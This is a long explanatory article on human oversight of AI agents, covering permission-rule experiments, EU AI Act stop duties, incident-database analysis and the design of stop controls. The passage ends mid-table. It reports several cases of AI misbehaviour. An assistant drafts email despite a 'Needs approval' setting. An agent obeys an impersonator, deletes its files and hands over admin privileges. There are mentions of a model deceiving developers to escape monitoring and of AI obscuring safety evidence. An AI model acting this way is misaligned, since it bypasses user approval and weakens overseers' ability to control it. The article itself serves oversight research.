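Some assistants that handle people's email, calendars and files already offer standing permission rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial products and found that Anthropic's Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". According to Anthropic, an employer can also choose the settings for all its staff, for instance to let Claude search email but not send it. OpenAI's listed options for ChatGPT range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions".

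The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a choice like this a second-order decision, meaning a decision about how to make later ones. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) argues that people should try to keep down the combined burden of deciding and of making mistakes. A firm rule, such as "allow" or "never", takes thought in advance but saves it later, so it suits someone who faces many similar decisions. "Ask" takes almost no thought in advance but leaves the user to decide later, which is sensible only if she will decide well then.

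### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared standing rules with two other designs. The analysis covers 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each spent about 11 minutes on a simulated day with an AI assistant that organized their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of those tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

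In one design, 34 people saw a plain description of every action, including any amount, recipient or data involved, and clicked "Allow" or "Deny".

Another 44 people had automated review. Yan told them that the assistant would prompt them only when it was unsure whether an action matched their request, and would handle everything else itself. An AI model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and sending ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones.

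The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began. They chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. No option was preselected. If the rule for an action was "Ask me first", the same "Allow" and "Deny" buttons appeared. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

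Participants didn't have to give reasons for their choices, and refusing an action took no more clicks than allowing it. The experiment therefore shows how often people allow unrequested actions when stopping them is easy, but it doesn't directly test the effect of having to justify a stop.

### Fewer prompts and weaker protection

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
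| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the order of the actions and differences between them, Yan estimates that the rule-setting group's rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 fewer blocked actions per person. The rule-setting group's rate was also 14.5 points lower than the automated-review group's, but this gap was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

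The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but did not reliably save time on the first day. People who set rules spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and 31 seconds choosing their rules. They would choose the rules only once, so on each later day like this one they might save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything.

The groups were not fully random. After randomly assigning people to the three designs, Yan recruited more for the rule-setting group alone because it was small. The extra recruits did not create the gaps, which were slightly larger in the original random sample, at 25 and 19 points. But only 16 of the 94 people in that sample had set rules. An even three-way split would rarely produce such a small group by chance, so either the split was uneven or more people gave up on the rule-setting version. If many gave up, those who finished may have been unusual.

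Unrequested actions are also not always harmful. Most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm their flight, and some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The experiment measured whether people kept the assistant to its task, which is not quite the same as whether they failed to stop it when they should have.

### Choosing "ask" instead of an answer

The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 unrequested actions led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, people had approved 90% by hand.

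The rule-setters' weaker protection came entirely from their decisions at the prompts, not from their firm rules. Those rules blocked 31 unrequested actions and let 15 run. If the rule-setters had then approved actions at the same rate as the people who were asked about every action, they would have blocked about 61% of unrequested actions, slightly more than the 59.6% in that group. Setting rules in advance can help only if people make the decision then, and most of these people had chosen to be asked each time.

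Private data is the clearest case. None of the requested jobs needed any, so "never" would have blocked both attempts to read it and left the jobs unaffected. Only ten people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". Of the 70 attempts, 36 went ahead, 32 of them with the user's approval.

But the participants could not have known that, and a firm rule can block actions the user needs. Someone who chose "never" for spending lost the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. The 16 "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the user's requests required. With categories this broad, choosing "ask" was a reasonable way to avoid such mistakes.

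Uncertainty about future cases doesn't explain every choice of "ask", though. Before the task, everyone answered two sample questions in each category. In 22 cases, a rule-setter answered "never" to both or "automatically" to both, and in ten of those the person still chose "ask" as the rule. Of the unrequested actions that reached rule-setters as prompts, 56 matched a question they had answered with "never", and they approved 24 of these. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, such as a low price.

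This makes surveys about limits hard to interpret. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of software practitioners said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, a far larger share than the ten in 35 who made "never" their rule for private information. Software practitioners may be stricter, but saying "never" in a survey is also easier than giving up what the assistant might do with the data.

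### Why rule-setters approved more

The table shows how often people approved each unrequested action when a prompt appeared.

| Unrequested action | Approved each action | Automated review | Set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
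| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts. People in the other two groups saw all seven, but rule-setters saw a prompt only if their rule for it was "ask". The ten people who had chosen "never" for private data would probably have refused to let the assistant read their messages, and the 74% doesn't include them.

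But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 46 actions that firm rules settled had reached a prompt instead, and people had refused every one, rule-setters would still have approved 133 of 245 (54%), compared with 40% among people who decided on each action separately.

Alternatively, people may have felt that their own rule had already screened the action. An "ask" rule screens nothing, but someone who has just set up four rules may assume that any action that reaches her has passed some kind of check. The automated-review group's results cast some doubt on this explanation. People in that group knew that a prompt meant the assistant was unsure, which should have made them warier, yet they approved slightly more than people who had no such warning. Participants may have paid little attention to why a prompt had appeared.

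Having rules might also make people feel more in control, and so more willing to take risks. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found this kind of effect in *Misplaced Confidences*, when they asked students to fill in a questionnaire for a new campus website. Some students learned that the site would publish their profile, others that it would publish a random half of the profiles. The second group had less control and a lower risk of exposure, yet they answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. In Yan's experiment, though, people reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

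Choosing "ask" may have changed how people saw the prompts. A person who has considered and rejected "never" has, in a sense, already said that she might agree. The categories could also have shifted her attention from whether she had asked for travel insurance to whether she minded spending $12. The experiment did not test either idea.

Approval fatigue is an unlikely cause, because the people who got the most prompts approved the smallest share of unrequested actions. Rule-setters don't seem to have rushed, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the group that approved everything.

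The three designs differed in when people made decisions, how broad each decision was, and how many and which prompts they saw. Yan therefore treats the results as a comparison of whole designs, not as evidence about the effect of writing one's own rules. To isolate that effect, researchers could have half the participants set rules, then show everyone the same prompts regardless of any rules they had set. If the rule-setters still approved more than the other half, setting rules would be the cause.

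### Narrower rules

People may be more willing to set standing rules when the question is more specific. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 203 Americans train an imaginary assistant by deciding which pieces of their data it could share for particular tasks, such as booking a flight. Participants could allow or refuse sharing permanently, or decide for that one time and have the assistant ask again. On average, they chose "always share" for 33.8% of the data and "never share" for 10.7%, so they settled about 45% of decisions in advance, compared with 19% for Yan's participants. The studies differ in other ways, including the options they offered, so this is only weak evidence that narrower questions make people more willing to decide in advance.

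The same study shows the danger of making a wrong answer permanent. When the assistant requested data that was unnecessary for the task and participants wrongly believed that they needed to share it, they shared it 78% of the time, and in 30% of cases they chose "always". A careless "always" lets through every later action as well as the current one. When participants correctly recognised that data was unnecessary, they refused to share it 62.5% of the time, and most of these refusals were permanent.

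Wu and colleagues also built a model that predicted people's choices about sharing data with 85.1% accuracy, so that software could eventually make such decisions for them. But a model trained on the choices of people who share too much will tend to do the same.

Yan suggests that the assistant could propose narrower rules based on what the user has already approved. For example, if she keeps approving messages to the same colleague, it could offer to send those automatically and still ask about new recipients. She would then agree to a rule after seeing some real cases, rather than having to guess at all of them in advance.

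The insurance company's operator faces a similar choice. "Never delete" would stop her agent from removing duplicates. "Ask" would hold the deletion until she answered, but she would still have to judge 3,000 records on a Friday evening. A rule against merging or deleting records with different dates of birth could settle the doubtful cases before they reached her, and it would not depend on how tired or hurried she was.

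Even a firm rule works only if the software applies it correctly. In Yan's simulated day, every action came with a fixed category, but a real assistant has to work out the category itself. Yan tested how well a language model could do this with 120 software tools, such as one for sending email. A "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it was meant to block and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When the model asked the user about tools it was unsure of, the rule would have missed 11% of the tools it was meant to block, and 7% of the others would have been wrongly blocked or led to a needless prompt.

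An "ask" rule may not always make the assistant ask, either. When Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026 with a permission set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking them. An AI reviewer had apparently approved the action, and the only way to prevent this was to block the tool.

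## Who may stop an AI system, and on what evidence

Users and employers can write standing rules for an assistant, and governments also make rules about stopping AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them. The Act does not specify who should interrupt a system, how much evidence they need, or what happens to someone who stops one needlessly.

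### A stop button without instructions

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act lists what a high-risk system must allow its overseers to do. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also have a stop button, or some equivalent, that halts the system and leaves it in a safe state. The supplier must build in these abilities. The company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

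Oren Perez, a law professor, argues in *The Law of Stop* that these duties are incomplete. Neither specifies who may order a halt, on what evidence, or who answers for a halt that fails, comes too late or turns out to be needless. No public authority may press the button itself. If Article 14 covered the insurance company's agent, the company could keep its halt form and still have provided a stop button. Nothing in the article limits the burden of pressing the button, though a regulator might object that people who dread the form can't oversee the agent "effectively", as the article also requires.

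Article 14 puts a burden on going ahead in one situation. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance from camera footage, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is management by consent with two approvals, so if nobody answers, the deployer may not act against the person identified. The law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where the check would be disproportionate.

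Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system if it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk, which is a much lower standard than proof. The deployer judges for itself whether it has such a reason. If it does, it must also notify the supplier and the authorities, so, as with the halt form, only a decision to stop requires paperwork. Nobody has tested whether this discourages suspensions.

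None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The duties may never apply to the insurance company's agent, because the list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring and doesn't obviously include tidying customer records.

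People who have formal authority to stop a system may also be reluctant to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. It doesn't measure how common this is, and its example is of people who had no such authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

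### A button that anyone could press

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator without giving a reason first. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but none pressed the marked button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

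No form or rule discouraged those riders from acting. They may have overlooked the button, misjudged the danger or left the problem to someone else. Unlike the insurance company's operator, they had no duty to watch the machine, so their inaction is weak evidence about what she would do. But the case does show that people sometimes fail to stop a machine even when they have permission and a marked button.

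After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign or the news coverage of the first accident may have helped, but one quick response could also be luck.

Encouraging people to press an escalator's stop button is risky, because an abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. London lets anyone use the emergency systems on its railways but fines people who do so "without reasonable cause". This means nobody has to justify a stop while someone is in danger, although people who are unsure what counts as reasonable may still hesitate. Penalties don't prevent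 all misuse either. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

Letting anyone stop an AI agent would be risky. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. An agent therefore needs a way to check who is giving the order that is quick enough not to delay a real emergency stop.

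Under California's rules for oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. An abrupt halt can itself cause a chemical release, so it makes sense to leave the final decision to someone who knows how to shut the plant down safely. However, the employee who notices the danger has to persuade the operator, and the rules don't specify how much evidence that should take.

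### Counting the systems that nobody stopped

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents, of which Perez set aside 80 to develop the method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, whether anything had stopped the system, and whether anything could have. Perez wrote rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the whole collection, and personally decided some of the hardest cases. AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

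| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents (80%). In 340 of these, somebody could have used an existing stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something it required was missing. Perez concluded that in 506 of those cases the missing part was legal or institutional, usually because the means to intervene existed but nobody had clear authority to use them or to make someone else use them. The remaining 126 would have required new technology.

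The pattern was different for AI agents. In 30 of the 35 incidents where an agent could have had a stop but lacked one, the technology to stop it was missing. The technology was also missing in 51 of the 64 incidents that involved physical harm. In most of these cases, giving someone the authority to halt an agent would therefore have achieved little without a technical means of doing so.

The finding that most gaps were legal depends heavily on one rule. The models had to count deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. If those 331 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. Perez accepts that some readers would call many of them technical, because nobody can reliably screen such content in advance.

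What counts as a stop is also debatable. Perez recorded a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. But when a shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child, Perez recorded no stop, because the harm was already complete. The models agreed 80% of the time on what, if anything, had stopped a system and 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. They could also agree on a wrong answer, and Perez changed five of the 24 mostly difficult cases rechecked after the models had agreed on them.

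The largest problem is that the database may leave out many successful stops, because reporters are less likely to hear about an incident when little happened. As an invented example, suppose that AI systems start to do something dangerous 1,000 times and people stop them in 800 cases. If reporters hear about 5% of those 800 cases and 80% of the other 200, the database will contain 40 stops and 160 failures to stop. Nothing will have stopped the system in 80% of the recorded incidents, even though people stopped it in 80% of all cases. Perez points out that the database does include near misses, but it still can't show how often people stop dangerous AI systems in general, just as a list of plane crashes can't show how often pilots abandon bad landings.

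The 340 unused stops are the most similar to the missed stops that concern the insurance company. Perez didn't record whether anyone would have had to justify using them, so they don't show that the burden of justifying a stop kept people from acting. Some people may not have known that their system was doing harm. The number is also probably too high, because the two models often disagreed about whether a stop had been available or only possible, and Perez classed unresolved cases as available.

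### Seven laws out of forty

Perez also examined 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Chinese regulations and two Korean laws. Most cover the supply or use of a service. Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping an AI system while it runs, and none of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume.

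Korea's older law comes closest to specifying who has to justify what. The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The agency must first identify an imminent danger, and the company must then justify continuing. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the law spreads the power across the whole government without making any single body responsible for using it.

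California's law on advanced AI and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither gives the authority receiving the reports the power to interrupt a model. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The laws do not specify what the authority should do next.

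The survey leaves out laws on older activities in which companies now use AI, such as driving. California did not need a special AI law to suspend the permits for Cruise's driverless taxis in 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian. The figure of seven in 40 therefore understates governments' power to stop AI systems, particularly in industries with an established safety regulator, though an agent that edits customer records has no such regulator.

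### Who had to make the case in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, for a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

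According to *The Law of Stop*, the government cited a demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards when it stopped Anthropic's models, but it disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process "grounded in technical facts". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the method.

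A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models hard to withdraw, but that doesn't make its objections to the June order wrong.

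When a company decides whether to release a model, the burden of proof can fall on the people who want to release it. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The government didn't have to prove anything, and the default was to hold the model back. Perez describes a similar, earlier decision about an Astra model. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, so it paused internal uses that didn't meet stricter security controls but continued development.

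Shelving an unreleased model usually disrupts fewer people than withdrawing a released one, because nobody depends on it yet. It therefore makes sense to demand more evidence of safety before a release than a company must produce each day afterwards. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged its own model against it, and a company under commercial pressure could lower the standard or interpret the results generously.

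### When to stop first and argue later

The best argument for letting a government stop an AI model on incomplete evidence is that some harm can't be undone. In the earlier threshold model, with no form to fill in, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds C / (H + C). Suppose a needless withdrawal causes a loss of 50 (C), because many people rely on the AI model. If the possible harm (H) is 100, the government should act only when the chance of harm is above 33%. If the possible harm is a catastrophe of 10,000, it should act when the chance is above 0.5%.

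If the evidence suggests a 10% chance of that catastrophe, leaving the model running has an expected loss of 1,000, whereas withdrawing it has an expected loss of 45. A court that required a catastrophe to be more likely than not would still leave the model running. A judge could accept a 10% chance as a "catastrophic risk" but might still find that it isn't "imminent", because a danger that experts discover early may be months away. The air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods's study faced the same difficulty.

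Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on much less evidence than they required to return it to service. China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the European regulator on 12 March and the American one on 13 March, within days of the aircraft's second fatal crash and before anyone had formally established the cause. American airlines could fly it again only after each aircraft had received specified repairs. The regulators did have two crashes to act on, which are stronger evidence than a demonstrated way around a chatbot's safeguards.

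The argument for making the government prove its case before ordering a stop is that officials can be wrong, or act for reasons unrelated to safety, while other people bear the losses. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the ban, partly because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second ban with much the same effect. Permits for deepwater drilling fell by about 71%, according to research that Perez cites. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself may account for some of the drop in permits and the bankruptcies.

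A stop also does less good if the danger moves elsewhere. If Anthropic was right that other public models had similar abilities, attackers could have used those while Anthropic's customers waited. In the threshold model, H should include only the harm that a stop would prevent. Anyone outside the government would need to see the government's evidence to judge whether the June order met that test.

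A government could also order a stop first and justify it soon afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a system after certain kinds of incident. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have to answer within five days, and a court could then review the order. This process would limit how long an unjustified stop could last without delaying an urgent one. However, the bill covers only incidents that have already happened, and it sets no time limit on an order. Perez would require every order to state its reasons and to expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary.

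The developer usually has most of the evidence, wherever the law places the burden of proof. It designs the safety tests and interprets the results, and Anthropic's safety policy warns that future AI systems may do much of the research behind risk assessments while being able to obscure evidence. A government that has to prove danger without access to the developer's tests may fail even when the danger is real, as Thiokol's engineers did before the *Challenger* launch. Making the developer prove safety gives it a reason to run more tests, but also to choose tests that its model will pass. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to this, but no law guarantees that the evaluators will see what they need.

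## Setting defaults, reasons and time limits in an oversight interface

The AI Act requires a stop button on high-risk systems, but companies must still decide what happens if nobody presses it, how much it stops and how much work it takes to press. According to *The Law of Stop*, researchers have mostly studied the human supervisor and paid little attention to the design of the stop itself. Designers therefore have to make several of these choices by reasoning and calculation.

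### When nobody answers

An agent that prompts its operator and gets no answer can go ahead or wait. There is a good case for going ahead, because most of what agents do is harmless and an agent that waits all night for a click isn't much use. People who tire of answering prompts may also switch them off. The case for waiting is that the agent can't tell from silence whether the operator has checked the action, such as a deletion, or is at lunch.

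The right default depends on the action. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) cites a recommendation that humans approve consequential or irreversible actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people the ones that are irreversible, affect outsiders or are unlike anything the agent has done before.

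It also matters whether halting is itself dangerous, as it can be in an oil refinery. If the insurance company's agent halts halfway through moving customer records from an old database to a new one, some records may be in neither. Together, these two considerations suggest the following defaults, which nobody has tested as a set.

| | Halting partway is safe | Halting partway is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
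| Someone can undo the action | Go ahead and keep a record | Go ahead, finish, and undo it later if necessary |
| Nobody can undo the action | Wait for approval | Wait for approval before starting; once started, finish or move to a safe state prepared in advance |

Whether someone can undo an action often depends on how soon they notice the mistake. If the company keeps deleted records for 30 days, it can reverse a wrongful deletion only if someone notices it in that time. Even so, making an action reversible may help more than choosing the right default. The agent could move the 3,000 records to a holding folder and delete them a month later, much as YoloFS holds back changes to files. The operator would then have a month to check them instead of two minutes.

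Commercial agents tend to be less selective. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 systems in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while they ran. Initial restrictions varied widely. The coding agent Aider had no barrier between itself and the rest of the user's computer, while Codex worked in a closed environment without network access. Users who click "always allow" gradually widen an agent's permissions, and none of the systems had a principled way to narrow them again. Letting permissions expire would be one remedy.

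A default also needs software to enforce it. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* distinguishes checkpoints that the surrounding software enforces from those that depend only on the agent following an instruction to ask. An agent that overlooks such an instruction will go ahead without asking. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the operator has been notified but has no control.

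### Stopping only part of the work

The insurance company's halt button stops all the agent's work until Monday. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people avoid emergency stops because the interruption is costly and restarting takes time. They let the process run instead, and may look for an unofficial workaround.

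Herrmann offers no experiment to support this, but the threshold model shows why it could be reasonable. Suppose every halt costs 20 in restarting, whether or not the action was harmful. With H at 100 and C at 5, the operator should stop an action only when the chance of harm is above 23.8%, compared with 4.8% if restarting is free. If she could hold just the deletion, at a restart cost of 1, her threshold would be 5.7%. The company can abolish a pointless form, but the cost of restarting is a real loss, and telling operators to ignore it would lead to worse decisions, so the company has to make restarting cheaper.

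Herrmann proposes interventions that change a system's behaviour temporarily and leave it ready to resume. In one example, trucks brake automatically when something gets too close. Cars joining a motorway can trigger the brakes unnecessarily, so some drivers switch the system off there and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the system for a set time, and signalled when it was active again, would prevent this.

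Automatic resumption suits a safety device, but it could be dangerous in an agent. If the operator suspended the deletion for an hour and forgot about it, the records would disappear when the hour ended, because the pause would only have given her more time to veto the deletion. For irreversible actions, it would be safer for the agent to resume only when someone tells it to.

Pausing and resuming a system takes the least thought, as when a driver stops a self-parking car while children walk past. A person can also temporarily take over the task or change the data or rules the system uses. The insurance company's operator could pause the deletion, sort out the doubtful records herself, or tell the agent to treat people with different birth dates as different customers in this batch. If she had to give that instruction every week, the company should make it permanent.

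A partial stop can leave a misguided agent free to merge the same customers' records somewhere else, so operators still need a way to stop it completely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists separate powers for reviewers, including stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to a tool and reversing actions that the agent has prepared but not completed.

### When changing control is costly

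Taking over a task from an agent means working out what it has done so far, and handing the task back takes effort too. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) modelled the decision of when to switch control in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* In their model, an AI agent costs little to run, but each mistake makes further mistakes more likely for a while. A human costs more but can check the work, which makes one mistake less likely to lead to others. Each switch between them incurs a fee.

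Some evidence suggests that mistakes come in clusters. Two exploratory analyses, one of 163 sessions by coding agents and one of 950 test runs from a separate collection, found that knowing about earlier mistakes improved predictions of later ones.

They then trained software to choose when to switch control in a simulated project. In runs that began with the AI in charge, the human was in control 46% of the time at the baseline setting. This rose to 74% when mistakes were 1.5 times as likely to lead to more mistakes, and fell to 1% when they were half as likely to. A higher penalty for switching led to fewer switches, and whoever started in charge was in control for more of the run.

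Staying with the current arrangement can be rational. Suppose human control costs 6 an hour more than leaving the agent alone, and each change of control costs 4. The agent enters a two-hour risky period. Taking over and handing back would cost 8 for the two changes and 12 for the two hours of human control, or 20 in total, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents losses of more than 10 an hour.

If a human is already in charge, letting the agent work alone for two hours would save 12 in work and cost 8 in fees, so it is worthwhile only if the agent would cause losses of less than 2 an hour. If the losses would be between 2 and 10 an hour, whoever is in charge should stay in charge. If there were no fees for changing control, the human should be in charge whenever the agent's losses exceeded 6 an hour.

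An operator who leaves an agent running may therefore be judging correctly that stopping it isn't worth the trouble, even though her behavior looks just like status quo bias. To tell the two apart, a company could remove almost all the trouble of stopping the agent and see whether she still left it running. The students in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's aircraft problem could change their fleet at no cost, so switching fees can't explain their choices.

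The model covers longer periods of supervision, explicitly excludes emergency stops, and assumes that the supervisor learns of each mistake at once. Yan, Roze and colleagues note that if mistakes are discovered late, they accumulate while the supervisor waits for trouble, and steady supervision may be more valuable.

### Who gives a reason, and when

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to justify stopping an AI agent and others to justify letting it continue. Related evidence, such as the antibiotic trial in which doctors had to justify prescribing, can suggest what such an experiment would find but can't replace it.

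*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a test in which intervening takes more work than letting an action go ahead. An AI model supervises another agent and receives a prompt before every irreversible action. It can allow the action by answering "proceed", but to intervene it has to give a reason of one or two sentences and supply a valid replacement action. It can intervene only once in a run. Supplying the replacement may be harder than giving the reason, because a supervisor can recognise that a payment is wrong without knowing what to do instead.

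Researchers could adapt this setup to run the missing experiment by giving some supervisors a version in which "proceed" also requires a reason. They could run it thousands of times with AI supervisors, but they would also need human supervisors to learn how people respond to an annoyed manager.

Until then, a company has four options. Asking for no reasons is quick and deters nobody, but the company learns little from its operators' decisions. If an operator must give a reason for stopping, whoever restarts the work can see what was wrong, and the agent may be able to use the reason to fix the problem, but the requirement also discourages stops. Requiring a reason for continuing could make the operator examine an action she would otherwise approve without checking, but if she had to write one for every harmless action, her reasons would soon become meaningless. Requiring both treats the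 two choices equally but creates the most work.

Asking for reasons at the right time could reduce these drawbacks. Giving a reason can improve a decision, as it did for Tao and colleagues' students, but only if the person gives it before deciding. It therefore makes sense to ask the operator for a reason to continue before a grave action, while the agent waits. She can give a reason for stopping afterwards, because harm may occur while she is typing. This removes the delay, but she may still hesitate if she expects her manager to hold a needless stop against her.

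Random sampling could keep the two burdens equal without creating much work. Suppose the company asks for an explanation after a random 5% of decisions, whether the operator stopped the agent or let it continue, and each explanation has a burden of 10. The expected burden is then 0.5 for either choice, so her threshold stays at 4.8%. She would write about 50 explanations for every 1,000 actions. But most stops would come without an explanation, so whoever restarted the agent would sometimes have to ask her why she stopped it.

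Operators can pick a reason from a menu faster than they can type one, and menu choices are easier to count, but free text lets them describe a problem that the menu's designer didn't foresee. Doctors dismissing drug warnings entered meaningless answers in both formats. Asking for a specific fact may help more. An operator can answer "Which records look wrong?" in two clicks, and the answer gives the next person something to check.

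*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests asking reviewers questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval. The insurance company's operator may well benefit, for instance if she needs the cleaned-up records for a report on Monday.

### Making people think before they accept

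Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a design that interrupts quick acceptance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time.

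Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they made their own choice before seeing the advice, clicked a button to request it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked a correct ingredient or followed the AI's mistake.

| | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
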